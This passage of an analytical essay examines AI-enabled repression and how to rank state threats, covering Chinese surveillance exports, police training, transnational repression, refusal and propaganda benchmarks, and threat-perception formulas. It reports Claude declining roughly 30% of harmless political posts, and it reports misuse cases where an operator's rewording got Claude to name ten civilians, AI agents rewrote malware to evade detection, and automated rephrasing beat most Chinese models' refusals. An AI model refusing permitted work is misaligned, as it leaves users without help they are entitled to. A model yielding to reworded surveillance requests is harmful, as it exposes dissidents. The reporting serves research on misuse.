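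Demand for surveillance systems comes from the governments that buy them, but Chinese repression has probably made that demand easier to meet. Police contracts spurred Chinese companies to develop new software and gave them street video to train it on, and the companies that won them became more likely to export. A president who wants to watch the opposition can therefore buy a system that a larger police state has already paid to develop.

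It is harder to tell whether the equipment makes the buyers more repressive. Purchases during unrest coincide with worse elections, such as those in which the government harasses the opposition or the media are biased. But a government that fears losing power might hold such elections even if it bought no equipment. The data also don't show whether the equipment worked, or whom the police used it against. Beraja and colleagues know the price of only about 5% of the deals, so a system for a whole capital may count the same as one for an airport.

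Companies in democracies are in this business too. Germany had 124 deals for "smart city" systems, second to China's 158. The German company Bosch supplied security equipment for the bridge that links Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and an American company announced a deal with Kuwait. American companies don't favour autocracies, but they do sell to them. They averaged 0.8 deals with each of the 52 less democratic countries in the sample, or about 40 in total.

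Facial recognition exports are also a poor guide to the whole surveillance market because they exclude spyware. Israel's NSO Group sold governments Pegasus, a program that can take over a phone remotely, and investigators found it on the phones of journalists and dissidents in many countries. China would probably stand out less in a full count of surveillance exports than it does in facial recognition alone.

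### What police training can and cannot show

Police training spreads skills and personal contacts across borders. The host government offers a course, and the participants' government chooses whom to send. *China's Foreign Police Training* (Greitens, Kardon and Waltz, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, documented 863 Chinese courses for foreign police and internal security forces between 2000 and 2025. Participants came from at least 138 countries, 24 of which took part only in courses for several countries at once. The number of courses rose from 14 in 2010 to 138 in 2019, fell sharply during the pandemic and has only partly recovered.

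China has openly promoted its training of foreign police. In 2017 Xi Jinping told Interpol that China would train 20,000 police officers from developing countries over five years. Training is now part of Xi's Global Security Initiative, which presents domestic stability and the survival of governments as matters of international security. Greitens and colleagues note that the United States has the advantage in helping countries defend against outside attack, while China offers help against internal threats. Some governments, including Hungary, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, can get both kinds of help.

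A map of 138 countries is a misleading guide to how much Chinese police training contributes to repression, because it counts an officer's language course and a presidential guard's training as one event each. Much of the training is for ordinary police work, such as investigating drug crimes. Australia and western European countries sent people to fairly superficial courses, often in Chinese language. China has also trained the presidential guard of the Central African Republic and Cuba's Black Berets, whose job is to protect the regime.

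Greitens and colleagues counted only courses they could verify, so the true total is probably higher. The recent figures are especially uncertain because Chinese officials have promised places for up to 8,000 foreign officers since 2022, but the public evidence shows far fewer. Either local agencies have failed to deliver, which should worry an analyst less, or China has become more secretive, which should worry them more.

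The dataset also leaves out courses run by technology companies such as Huawei. This is a serious gap for AI, because the company that installs a camera network is the obvious one to teach the police how to search it. A separate Carnegie dataset covers more than 200 Chinese security agreements, but an agreement shows only that two governments want to be seen cooperating. It might lead to years of joint operations or to nothing.

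Neither dataset records what trainees did after they returned home. Finding out would require comparing police units before and after training, ideally alongside similar units that received no training. Counting other countries' programmes in the same way would also help. The United States has trained foreign police for decades, including some who served dictators, and data on China alone cannot show whose courses do more harm.

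Training foreign police may help China pursue its own critics abroad. Greitens and colleagues list control over Chinese people overseas among the purposes of the Global Security Initiative, including pursuing dissidents and returning fugitives accused of corruption. It seems plausible that a police chief who has studied in Beijing would be quicker to detain someone when a Chinese colleague asks, but a list of courses can't confirm it.

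### Finding, impersonating and harassing exiles

Transnational repression is a government's pursuit of its critics in other countries. According to *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression* (2025), 48 governments used direct, physical methods against people in 103 countries between 2014 and 2024. Digital methods are less visible. ECNL (2026) lists surveillance, online harassment, disinformation and spyware among them, and notes that they let a state coerce people without security forces nearby.

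Suppose a government wants to silence an activist who has moved to Berlin. Its agents need to know where she lives, whom she works with and which relatives she left behind. In the past, an analyst who spoke her language might have spent days reading her friends' posts. A language model can translate the posts and draft a profile in minutes. An agent may then pose as a sympathiser, and a model can write his messages in the right dialect. If the government only wants to wear her down, a model can produce thousands of abusive comments, all worded differently to make the campaign harder for a platform's filters to detect.

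AI companies have now seen governments try most of these steps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Al-Monitor's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026) reports that the surveillance cases came from China, Iran and west Africa.

The clearest example of AI saving labour comes from China. *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an intelligence office for religious affairs had replaced "many teams of analysts" with one office, where an AI assistant helped produce thousands of investigations a month. Sabin doesn't say how many of the people investigated lived abroad. Chinese officials also used Claude to judge how politically sensitive social media posts were and to pick people for "control", which could mean coercive questioning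 or closer monitoring. Iranian operators used Claude to build a Firefox extension that collected people's identities from social networks.

Other cases involve exiles more directly. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) describes an operation with more than 255 fake social media accounts ready to use. Anthropic banned the operators before it saw any sign that they had used the accounts on real targets. Another group planned to attack journalists at an exile news outlet with bots and mass reporting, which means filing enough complaints to get a victim's account suspended, but the evidence doesn't show that the group carried out the attack. In a third case, a system automatically reviewed at least 15 to 30 foreign news articles a day.

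Spies already use AI for more intrusive methods. Anthropic found a group, probably linked to Russian intelligence, that took over WhatsApp accounts and copied conversations in bulk. It turned off read receipts so that the owners wouldn't notice. Its victims included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. When security software detected the group's malware, its AI agents rewrote the code until it escaped detection. This was espionage against a wartime enemy, but the same way of taking over accounts would work on an exiled journalist.

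Such abilities are spreading quickly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out highly autonomous attacks. By September 2026 it had found criminals and lone individuals using AI in the same way. Small governments can benefit too. In Mali, a single consultant to the security authorities used Claude to build a system that gathered data from the country's mobile operators and compiled dossiers on people. This system was domestic, but a government that can build one for its own population could probably build a smaller one for its exiles.

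These cases are good evidence that governments are using AI to save labour, but much weaker evidence that exiles are already suffering more. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) of the Citizen Lab in Toronto welcome the operational detail in Anthropic's report, because earlier warnings had relied mostly on what the technology might do. But they also note that the report does not connect any of this reconnaissance to a physical attack. The report covers what one company could detect in a few months, and Anthropic chose its most notable cases. Some attributions are also uncertain. For example, Anthropic has only low confidence that one operator was a contractor for a state security agency.

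Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Sabin that AI is making surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Governments may later target more people, because cheap investigations could make it worthwhile to look into not only a dissident but also a student who shared the dissident's post.

### How much an AI company can do to stop it

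A government decides whom to pursue, but a company can refuse to help. Claude turned down several requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas. In a domestic surveillance case, it refused to write a report but produced guidance naming ten civilians after the operator reworded the request.

Anthropic banned all the accounts it linked to these operations, but the Malian government went on to run its system locally with other models, and Klein has seen other operators move to open-weight ones. None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, so a lead of several months in frontier AI does little to protect exiles.

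Pundyk and colleagues think companies should look for combinations of requests instead of obvious keywords. A request to find someone's location is often innocent, but it is much more suspicious when the same user also asks about the person's political views and weaknesses. The researchers also suggest that companies warn whole exile communities in their own languages. Google and Apple already notify users whom state-backed hackers have attacked, but someone whom a government profiles with Claude may never have used Claude, so Anthropic might not know how to reach her.

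### Political restrictions inside Chinese models

A downloaded model can also limit what people abroad can do. A Chinese developer decides what its model will refuse, partly to satisfy Chinese regulators. Once the model is on a computer in Toronto, it can refuse a user's request without any Chinese official seeing it.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested four American models, four Chinese models and two small open-weight ones. In the main experiment, the models received 216 requests from an imaginary citizen for help with lawful, non-violent political activities. The researchers varied whether each request supported or opposed the government, and whether it involved organising other people or only expressing an opinion. They also changed the city names so that the same request could be about China, a foreign democracy or an invented country.

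Changing the place name greatly changed how often Chinese models refused. They refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about a foreign democracy and 29% of those about an invented country. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and directed the user to official channels.

Chinese models refused requests to organise people more often (60%) than requests to express an opinion (33%). They even refused 54% of requests to organise in support of the government. This resembles the pattern that earlier researchers found in Chinese censorship, which tolerates some complaints but suppresses anything that might bring people together. The models are cruder than the censors, however, because they refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone, even though most of the models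 could correctly label such requests as not mobilising people.

American models also refused 23% of the requests about China, but almost none of the others. Liu and colleagues don't know why. The refusals might be meant to protect users from arrest, or they might reflect the caution of Chinese text in the training data. Either way, an organiser in Shanghai gets a less helpful assistant, though the Chinese models are far more restrictive.

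A separate test produced much less clear results about nationality. Liu and colleagues asked the models for help with authoritarian projects, such as rigging elections and planning coups, and compared the refusals with those for other harmful requests. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18 percentage points larger for the political requests. With only eight models, this could easily be chance. Of the 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, about a quarter produce a difference at least that large. The difference also disappears without GPT-4o and Gemini. So although a model's origin helps predict whether it will assist a protester in China, it doesn't reliably predict whether it will refuse to assist a dictator.

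The refusals of Chinese models are also easy to get around. In preliminary results, an automated search for new wordings got past about three quarters of their English-language refusals of authoritarian requests, but a much smaller share of Claude's and Gemini's. A first refusal from a Chinese model is therefore mostly a delay for a patient government employee.

The experiment couldn't show whether the restrictions are part of the model itself, in which case every downloaded copy has them, or come from filters on the developer's servers. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and those about a foreign country shrank by 42 points. The models also gave vague or heavily qualified answers to 23% of political requests, compared with 2% in English. An exile who gets such an answer may not realise that the model has refused to help.

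For now, an exile in Toronto can switch to another model. The restrictions would do more harm in a country where a cheap Chinese model is the only good one available in the local language, or where schools and newspapers have built their software on it.

### Which models will write propaganda for a state

Governments also use AI to influence the public in other countries. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily 17 models from eight companies would help with this. The researchers' monitoring system collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. Software picks out claims that would be harmful if many people believed them, and drops those that a fact-check finds to be true. The models then receive four kinds of request to promote each claim, from a plain request for a social media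 post to one that asks the model to play a news influencer.

The researchers used another AI model to grade the answers. An answer counted as complying if it repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse, and the grades matched human ones about 92% of the time. The researchers ran two more tests, one with harmless political facts and one with well-founded criticisms of China, such as that Chinese troops violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. The table shows compliance rates for six of the models.

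| Model | Developer's country | Claims from state campaigns | Harmless facts | Statements critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 76% | 99% | 92% |
| Ministral 14B | France | 91% | 96% | 98% |

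The models most willing to help with Russian propaganda came from Mistral, a French company. They were more compliant than most Chinese models and often invented details that made a claim worse. In one earlier example, a Mistral model added an accusation about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons".

Nationality matters much more for statements critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with requests for these statements 78 percentage points less often than with requests for harmless facts. The gap was 64 points for Kimi K3 and 55 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was only seven for Z.ai's GLM 5.2, so a Chinese developer can evidently release a model without this behaviour. Part of Kimi K3's gap came from a filter on the company's own service, which blocked 55 of 200 prompts. Someone who ran the model privately would avoid that filter, but not necessarily any restrictions in the model itself.

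This also makes Kimi's good score on state campaigns harder to interpret, since some of its refusals may come from a habit of avoiding sensitive subjects rather than from spotting propaganda. Claude's low score is hard to interpret for a different reason. The Claude models often decline to write political posts of any kind, including roughly 30% of the harmless ones.

Quelle and colleagues tested whether models would write the posts, so their results don't show whether anyone would believe them. All the prompts were in English, and the researchers suspect that models are less careful in other languages. The claims came only from Russia, China and Iran, so the benchmark would not detect a model that refuses to spread Iranian claims but writes for an American or Israeli campaign.

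### Whether models have authoritarian attitudes

Models from authoritarian countries might also slowly win foreign users over to authoritarian ideas. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from China, the European Union, Russia and the United States for authoritarian attitudes. Following a standard theory in social science, it looked for submission to authority, strong attachment to traditional norms, and support for harming people when the authorities approve.

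Their tests ranged from artificial to fairly realistic. The models responded to statements from 15 questionnaires designed for people, first by choosing an option and then in their own words. The models also chose what to do in 120 imaginary situations and answered 1,000 realistic requests on political subjects, such as one for a policy statement on Saudi Arabia's politics. Another model checked the answers to these requests for authoritarian views presented without proper criticism.

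All the models agreed with many authoritarian statements on the questionnaires, but they expressed such views much less often in the realistic tasks. Country of origin did not predict which models would score highest. When the models answered in their own words, Russia's GigaChat gave authoritarian answers about 79% of the time, but YandexGPT, also Russian, did so only 15% of the time. China's DeepSeek scored 17%, well below the American Grok and the European EuroLLM at 52% each. These estimates have wide margins of error, and GigaChat's true figure could be as low as 52%.

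The result is limited evidence about China because only two of the 17 models are Chinese and all the prompts were in English. Nine models are American, and four of those are the same small model at different stages of training. Einwiller and colleagues also cite work by Buyl and colleagues that did find more authoritarian opinions in models from authoritarian countries. The safest reading is that companies within a country can differ greatly, so nationality alone is a bad way to choose a model.

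An operator's instructions to a model probably matter more. When Einwiller and colleagues added a simple authoritarian instruction, of the kind a chatbot's operator can write and its users never see, 15 of the 17 models became more authoritarian. A ministry that wants a chatbot to promote obedience can therefore start with almost any model, including an American one.

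## Criteria for naming the main threat

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei ranked the actors he fears will use AI to seize or keep power. He put the CCP first, followed by democracies with competitive AI, other non-democratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies. Critics such as Current Affairs don't deny that China's government is repressive, but they dispute that its repression makes it the main threat to anyone else.

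### Four actors in order

Amodei puts the CCP first because China is second only to the United States in AI, is the country most likely to overtake it, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China and in the autocracies that buy its surveillance technology. Exports are part of the case against China because it has made more known foreign sales of surveillance AI than any other country, and those sales go disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies.

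Amodei ranks democracies second as a threat because AI tools need so few people to run them. American law has safeguards against turning the army and the intelligence services on the population, such as the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches and the Posse Comitatus Act's limits on using soldiers as police. A government with enough AI might get around these safeguards without many officials cooperating. Amodei still wants democracies to have powerful AI, within limits, because he sees no other way to hold off autocracies. He compares democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it.

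The data-centre hosts come third because they can run frontier AI but not develop it. Most of their governments are also less repressive than China's, and governments that are more repressive, such as North Korea's, have no significant AI industry. AI companies come last because they lack the powers of a state.

The ranking seems to rest on two different tests. The first is whether a country has access to AI, political power *or* a history of repression. On that test the United States has a strong claim to first place, because its companies have the best models and its government is the most powerful in the world. But Amodei says he singles out China because it is the country that most *combines* AI strength, autocracy and a surveillance state. China easily comes first on this second test, since the United States is not an autocracy and North Korea has negligible AI capability.

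The combined test makes sense if the harm requires all three elements, as a totalitarian state at home probably does. A government that wants to use AI to coerce foreigners doesn't need to watch its own citizens first. For that threat, its form of government matters only if it affects how the state behaves abroad.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls it "curious" that companies rank below the governments that host data centres. His objection has some merit, because a company can use its strongest model for months before anyone outside has access, and a host government may never get that model at all. But a host government can arrest people, which probably matters more for repression as long as the company stays under the control of a functioning state.

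### A Gulf state with American chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a useful test of the third place. In May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would run largely on American chips.

The UAE's form of government closely resembles China's. Hereditary rulers govern the country, and political parties are illegal. It also has a record of surveillance. In 2016 the Citizen Lab found an attempt to put Pegasus spyware on the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, and the government has since imprisoned him. The UAE differs from China mainly in AI capability. Emirati laboratories train their own models, but these are behind the frontier.

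If the rulers seized the part of the campus that American companies run, they would have the chips immediately. The companies would try to lock their models and would stop sending new ones, and the US government would cut off further chips. But the rulers could download an open-weight model that was only some months behind, and the seized chips would work for years. That would probably be plenty for reading the messages of about 11 million residents, though not nearly enough to overpower the United States or China.

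The rulers might not need to seize anything to get computing time. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, also chairs G42, the Emirati company building the campus, and could presumably ask the company for it.

Third place therefore seems right for the UAE if the worry is conquest. If the worry is what a government could do to each person it rules, the UAE might belong much closer to China. If we count how many people each government rules, China is again far ahead, because it has more than 100 times as many. Amodei thinks data centres in countries like the UAE pose little risk unless they are very large, and he notes that they could help democracies compete with China. But "very large" may be the wrong standard for a small country's residents, because watching fewer people takes less computing power.

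The UAE has also fought in Yemen, and UN experts have described as credible reports that it armed one side in Sudan's civil war. The UAE denies doing so. Criteria that cover only AI capability, form of government and domestic surveillance would not account for its role in Yemen or its alleged role in Sudan.

### Autocratic or aggressive

Current Affairs would make conduct abroad the main test. Its case against the United States includes the Vietnam War and the wars that followed the September 11 attacks. It also includes Donald Trump's conduct: he has had people killed in the Caribbean on suspicion of drug trafficking, seized Venezuela's president, sought regime change in Iran and Cuba, and threatened to take Greenland by force. The magazine finds nothing comparable in China's record and concludes that the United States is a far greater threat to other countries. It sees no reason for Americans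 to fear repression inside China unless China is also aggressive.

Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the future. He would presumably name the United States as the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. He also objects to Amodei's suggestion that using AI to dominate other countries is even worse than using it for repression at home. Countries have always used technology to gain power over one another, and in his view that is not obviously good or bad. Yet he agrees with Amodei that the United States should not sell advanced chips to China. So someone can expect more AI-backed coercion from the United States than from China and still want the United States to stay ahead.

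Taiwan is a large omission from the magazine's comparison. The CCP claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. China's coast guard has also fired water cannon at Philippine ships in disputed waters. Still, China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States has fought several. An analyst who asks only which state has used more force abroad this century should answer the United States.

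One reply to Current Affairs is that repression matters regardless of who suffers it. China has about a sixth of the world's population, so making its government impossible to remove would be one of the worst things AI could do, even if China never invaded another country. Amodei similarly argues that AI-enabled autocracy would be worth preventing even if no country could dominate the others.

This answers the magazine's moral point better than its practical one. It gives other countries a reason to care about repression in China, but it doesn't show that an American lead would reduce that repression. Amodei thinks a coalition of democracies with much stronger AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. Denying them chips is one way to try. But the police in Xinjiang did a great deal of harm with technology far weaker than today's, so the coalition would probably have to hold China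 back a long way to make a noticeable difference to prisoners there.

The other reply is that intentions can change as power grows. For most of the period Current Affairs covers, China had little ability to fight far from home, so its restraint may show that its leaders are peaceful or only that they were weak. A Chinese government with a large lead in AI would have options that no previous one has had.

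That is a fair reason not to rely too heavily on China's record, but it applies to every state. If power tends to make governments more aggressive, we should worry about whichever country is ahead, currently the United States. The American record is also more informative in one respect, because it shows how a state behaved as the world's strongest.

### Whether autocracies start more wars

Form of government would be a reasonable proxy for aggression if autocracies started more wars than democracies. Political scientists have studied this for decades, and their results do not fully support either Amodei's position or that of Current Affairs.

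The best-supported finding is the democratic peace, meaning that democracies very rarely fight wars against each other. Some other cause, such as shared alliances or trade, might explain the pattern. In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, Kosuke Imai and James Lo (2021) calculated that an overlooked cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs of countries to explain it. They judged the link between democracy and peace to be at least five times as robust, in this sense, as the one between smoking and lung cancer.

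That finding is about pairs of democracies, so it gives much less comfort to other countries. In *The War-Proneness of Democratic Regimes* (1976), Melvin Small and J. David Singer found little sign that democracies were more peaceful overall, and researchers still disagree about whether they are. Denmark therefore has better grounds than Iran for expecting that the United States will not attack it. Judging by past disputes between democracies, the American threats over Greenland should end without a war.

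The data on the democratic peace count wars and military clashes, so they leave out much of what AI might be used for. The United States helped overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and neither case counts as a war between democracies. A hacking or propaganda campaign run by AI would look more like those operations than like an invasion. The democratic peace may therefore offer less protection against AI-enabled interference than against military attack.

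Autocracies also differ a good deal from one another. Jessica Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, divided them by asking whether powerful insiders can punish the leader and whether those insiders are civilians or soldiers. This produced four types:

- In a machine, civilian party officials can hold the leader to account.
- In a junta, military officers can do so.
- A boss is a civilian leader whom nobody can effectively restrain.
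- A strongman is a military leader in the same position.

Weeks then compared how often each type started military conflicts. Machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies, but juntas, bosses and strongmen were. She argues that civilian officials usually have a lot to lose from a failed war and can remove a leader who starts one, while military officers are more inclined to see force as a solution. She also argues that unrestrained leaders can survive a defeat, and that the people who fight their way to that position tend to be comfortable with violence.

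For decades after Mao Zedong's death in 1976, China looked much more like a machine than a boss regime. That has become less clear since Xi Jinping had the limit on presidential terms abolished in 2018 and took a third term as party leader in 2022. If senior officials can no longer restrain him, Weeks's results suggest that China is more dangerous to its neighbours than it was 20 years ago, even though its form of government has the same name.

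Her results also suggest the best answer to the claim that autocracy is only an internal trait. Insiders can restrain a leader because the leader needs them to run the police, the army and the party. If AI could do much of that work, the leader would need them less. AI-enabled repression could therefore turn a cautious machine regime into something closer to a boss regime, making the state more aggressive abroad. This is an inference, since no government has yet gone through such a change. Still, the possibility gives people outside China a selfish reason to care who controls its police.

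Mowshowitz argues that powerful AI would weaken the foundations of democracy too, because governments would no longer need large numbers of willing people to run the economy or carry out orders. A country could keep its elections while its leaders lost much of their reason to be careful. Anyone who uses form of government to predict behaviour should probably ask who can stop the leader, and ask again as AI takes over more of the state's work.

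### Capability, intent and nearness

Analysts of the Cold War faced the same problem of combining what a state can do with what it wants. Singer offered the simplest answer in *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma* (1958):

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because the formula multiplies capability by hostile intent, a state that lacks either one is no threat. Canadians live beside the world's strongest military and for most of the past century have hardly thought of it as a danger. The formula describes what leaders perceive, which may be wrong. They can measure tanks or chips fairly well, but they have to guess at intentions, and a frightened government may count the same evidence twice by treating a growing arsenal as proof of hostility.

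Stephen Walt instead asked why states form alliances. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), he tested his ideas mainly on the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, and concluded that states usually ally against the state that threatens them most, which isn't always the most powerful one. He named four things that make a state threatening.

The first criterion is aggregate power, which includes population, industry, armed forces and technology. A lead in AI would add to a state's power but not determine it. In *The Race to What?* (2026), a reply to a later essay by Amodei, the writer Stefan Bauschard asks why model capabilities should count as decisive when manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances matter too. He agrees that democracies need enough strength to deter aggression, but he finds the claim that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated",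 because nobody has explained how a small advantage in models becomes military domination.

The second criterion is proximity. Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States in the Cold War partly because the Soviet army was close and the American one was across an ocean. AI makes distance matter less for hacking and propaganda, but distance still matters almost as much as before for an invasion. Taiwan and the Philippines therefore have more to fear from China than Brazil does.

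Walt's third factor is offensive capability, the ability to threaten another state's territory or independence without unacceptable losses. In AI, the clearest public evidence of this comes from hacking tests, where the best American models have been well ahead. The fourth factor is aggressive intentions, as other states perceive them. The record that Current Affairs describes belongs under this factor, along with China's claims on Taiwan.

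Walt's four factors point to different main threats for different governments. For the Philippines the main threat is China, which is near, strong and pressing a territorial claim. For Venezuela it is the United States, which is nearer than China, has more offensive power and recently removed Venezuela's president. Neither government is mistaken. Walt did not say how to weigh the factors against each other, and thought nobody could know in advance which would matter most in a given case. His method is useful for checking that an analyst has not forgotten a factor, but not for choosing between two states when the factors conflict.

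Singer and Walt both wrote about threats from one state to another, so their criteria don't count a government that terrorises only its own people as a threat. To include domestic repression, an analyst has to add those people as possible victims and estimate the danger to them separately.

### A break-even calculation

Singer's formula becomes easier to use if we replace intent with the chance that a state misuses its AI in some period, such as the next ten years:

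threat = capability × chance of misuse

Suppose the stronger state has a capability of 1.0 and its rival has 0.8. The stronger state is the greater threat when

1.0 × its chance of misuse > 0.8 × the rival's chance of misuse.

If the rival has a 10% chance of misusing AI, the break-even point for a stronger state is 8%. At 9%, the stronger state would be the greater threat despite being slightly less likely to misuse AI, and at 5% it would be the smaller one.

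Which state is the main threat depends heavily on how the analyst measures capability. Anthropic cites an estimate that puts Huawei's 2026 output of AI computing power at about 4% of Nvidia's. If that ratio reflected the gap between the two countries, the break-even point would fall from 8% to 0.4%, and the United States would be the greater threat unless it were extremely trustworthy. But Chinese laboratories also use foreign chips, so the real gap is smaller. Measured by how thoroughly the police have adopted AI, China might well be the stronger state.

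Multiplying by capability also assumes that twice the capability does twice the harm, which is often wrong. We can allow for this by raising capability to a power, k:

threat = capability^k × chance of misuse

For repression at home, k may be close to zero, because once a model can read everyone's messages well enough, a better one adds little. The break-even point then equals the rival's chance of misuse, and capability no longer affects the comparison. For conquest, k may be much higher, because a small advantage may achieve nothing while a large one may decide the war. With k = 10, the weaker state's capability counts for only 0.8^10, or about 0.11. The stronger state would then be the greater threat even if it were only about an eighth as likely to misuse its AI.

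Who the victims are matters as much as the formula. Suppose state A, with capability 1.0, is a democracy that often uses force abroad, and state B, with capability 0.8, is an autocracy that represses its people but has fought few wars. The chances in this table are invented, and k is 1.

| People at risk | Chance that A misuses AI against them | Chance that B does | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
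| A's citizens | 10% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| B's citizens | 30% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Citizens of a democracy allied with A | 5% | 20% | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Citizens of an autocracy hostile to A | 30% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.08 |

B is the greater threat to the first three groups and A to the last. Amodei and Current Affairs could accept every number here and still name different states, if one was thinking mainly of people in China and the democracies and the other of people in countries like Iran and Venezuela. The result in the first row is also less secure than it looks, because A would become the main threat to its own citizens too if its government grew more willing to turn AI on them and the chance of that rose above 16%.

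Adding up the rows would also require deciding whether to count people or countries and how to weigh different harms. If B is as populous as China, its own citizens will dominate any total that counts people. The harms need weights because the table treats a year of censorship and a bombing campaign as equally bad.

Which state is the greater long-run threat to humanity may depend almost entirely on k. Suppose A has a 1% chance of using AI to impose lasting rule on the world and B has a 2% chance. If k is 1, the scores are 0.010 for A and 0.016 for B, so B is the greater threat. If world domination takes a very large lead and k is 10, B's score falls to about 0.002 and A is clearly the greater threat. We have no good way to estimate k for something that has never happened, and the two chances are little better than guesses, so an analyst who claims to know which state is the greater long-run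 threat is probably overconfident.

Even for people alive today, the estimates are often too rough to rank the threats. If B's chance of misuse could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the break-even point for A lies between 4% and 16%, so an estimate of 10% for A would not show which threat is greater. In that case, it would be more honest to name both as main threats than to pick one.

### What the official assessments count

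Governments make judgments of this kind too. The main public one from American intelligence agencies is the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published in March. Congress requires the assessment, and Tulsi Gabbard (2026), then the director, told the Senate that it covers threats to American citizens, the homeland and American interests.

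In its 2026 threat assessment, ODNI called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", noted its use in combat and named China as the most capable competitor, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). But AI is far from the top of the assessment's list of threats. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) reports that the leading concerns in the homeland section were drug cartels, a Venezuelan gang, migration and terrorism. The part on AI takes up about a page, although Defense One describes AI as a major subtheme of the whole document.

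ODNI's assessment concentrated on direct, serious threats to the United States, mainly over the next year. That scope is sensible for an official deciding where to send agents and money, but poor for judging AI-enabled repression, because it gives little weight to foreign victims or to a danger that takes ten years to develop. It also excludes what the American government might do with AI, either to foreigners or to its own citizens. According to Defense One, the assessment omits disinformation too, even though propaganda is one of the main tools of repression.

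China's Ministry of State Security has a very different idea of what needs protecting. In an article that Cowhig translated in September 2026, its minister, Chen Yixin, describes AI as a new arena for rivalry among the major powers and wants China to keep the initiative. The ministry warns of danger to Party rule, AI-made weapons, AI-assisted spying on China and threats to "ideological security".

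The ministry would therefore see someone in Shanghai who uses AI to organise a protest as a potential threat, while Amodei would see them as a potential victim. Because the ministry treats the Party's security as part of national security, it has no reason to count AI-enabled repression as a harm and may well see it as a defence. The government's plan for spreading AI through Chinese society includes uses in public safety and law enforcement.

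| | American intelligence agencies | China's Ministry of State Security |
|---|---|---|
| What they aim to protect | US citizens, territory and interests | National security, including Party rule |
| Main AI concern | China as the most capable competitor | Hostile speech, espionage and weapons |
| What they leave out | Misuse by the US government, most harm to foreigners | Harm to people whom the Party represses |

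The US and Chinese governments do write about each other's abuses in other documents. The State Department publishes yearly reports on human rights in other countries, including China, and China's State Council publishes its own on human rights in the United States. Neither government's reports cover its own country. An analyst could learn a good deal from reading both sets, but would still need evidence from people who work for neither government.

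The assessors also have interests in the result. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took over the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026, including broad questions of domestic technology and economic policy. The official who oversees estimates of the Chinese threat now also helps to make policies that a larger threat would justify. This is a good reason to ask whether next year's assessment rests on evidence that outsiders can check, though it doesn't show that anyone has changed an estimate. Chen's position is more awkward, because his ministry would probably gain staff, money and powers from any new threat to Party rule.

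Private assessors have interests too. The Decoder, a news site, reported that critics of Amodei's January essay pointed to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Others accused the company of stoking fear to limit competition. A ranking with the CCP first and AI companies last suits an American AI company that sells to the military. But Amodei included his own industry and ranked democracies second, though they include some of his most important customers. Those parts of his ranking deserve more weight because they go against his interests.

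The ranking of threats looks different from inside a Chinese laboratory. Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, describes a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu fears a future in which a few technology companies hold most of the world's resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI. He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it, and thinks everyone should have cheap, open access to the most advanced models. That view suits his employer, which gives its models away. We also can't tell how Liu would rank the CCP, because he cut one passage short out of worry about the censors and would probably have left out any criticism of the Party.

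Publishing a ranking of threats can also affect the danger it describes. In September 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones on slowing AI development. A freelance policy adviser replied in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026) that China was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger". The adviser also cited research finding that negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat, though the study did not cover political leaders. Chinese officials have bargained with governments that said worse, so the label alone probably wouldn't stop them from negotiating. It could still make it harder to persuade voters in democracies to support cooperation with a country they have been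 told is the main threat.

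## Whether the answer depends on which state leads

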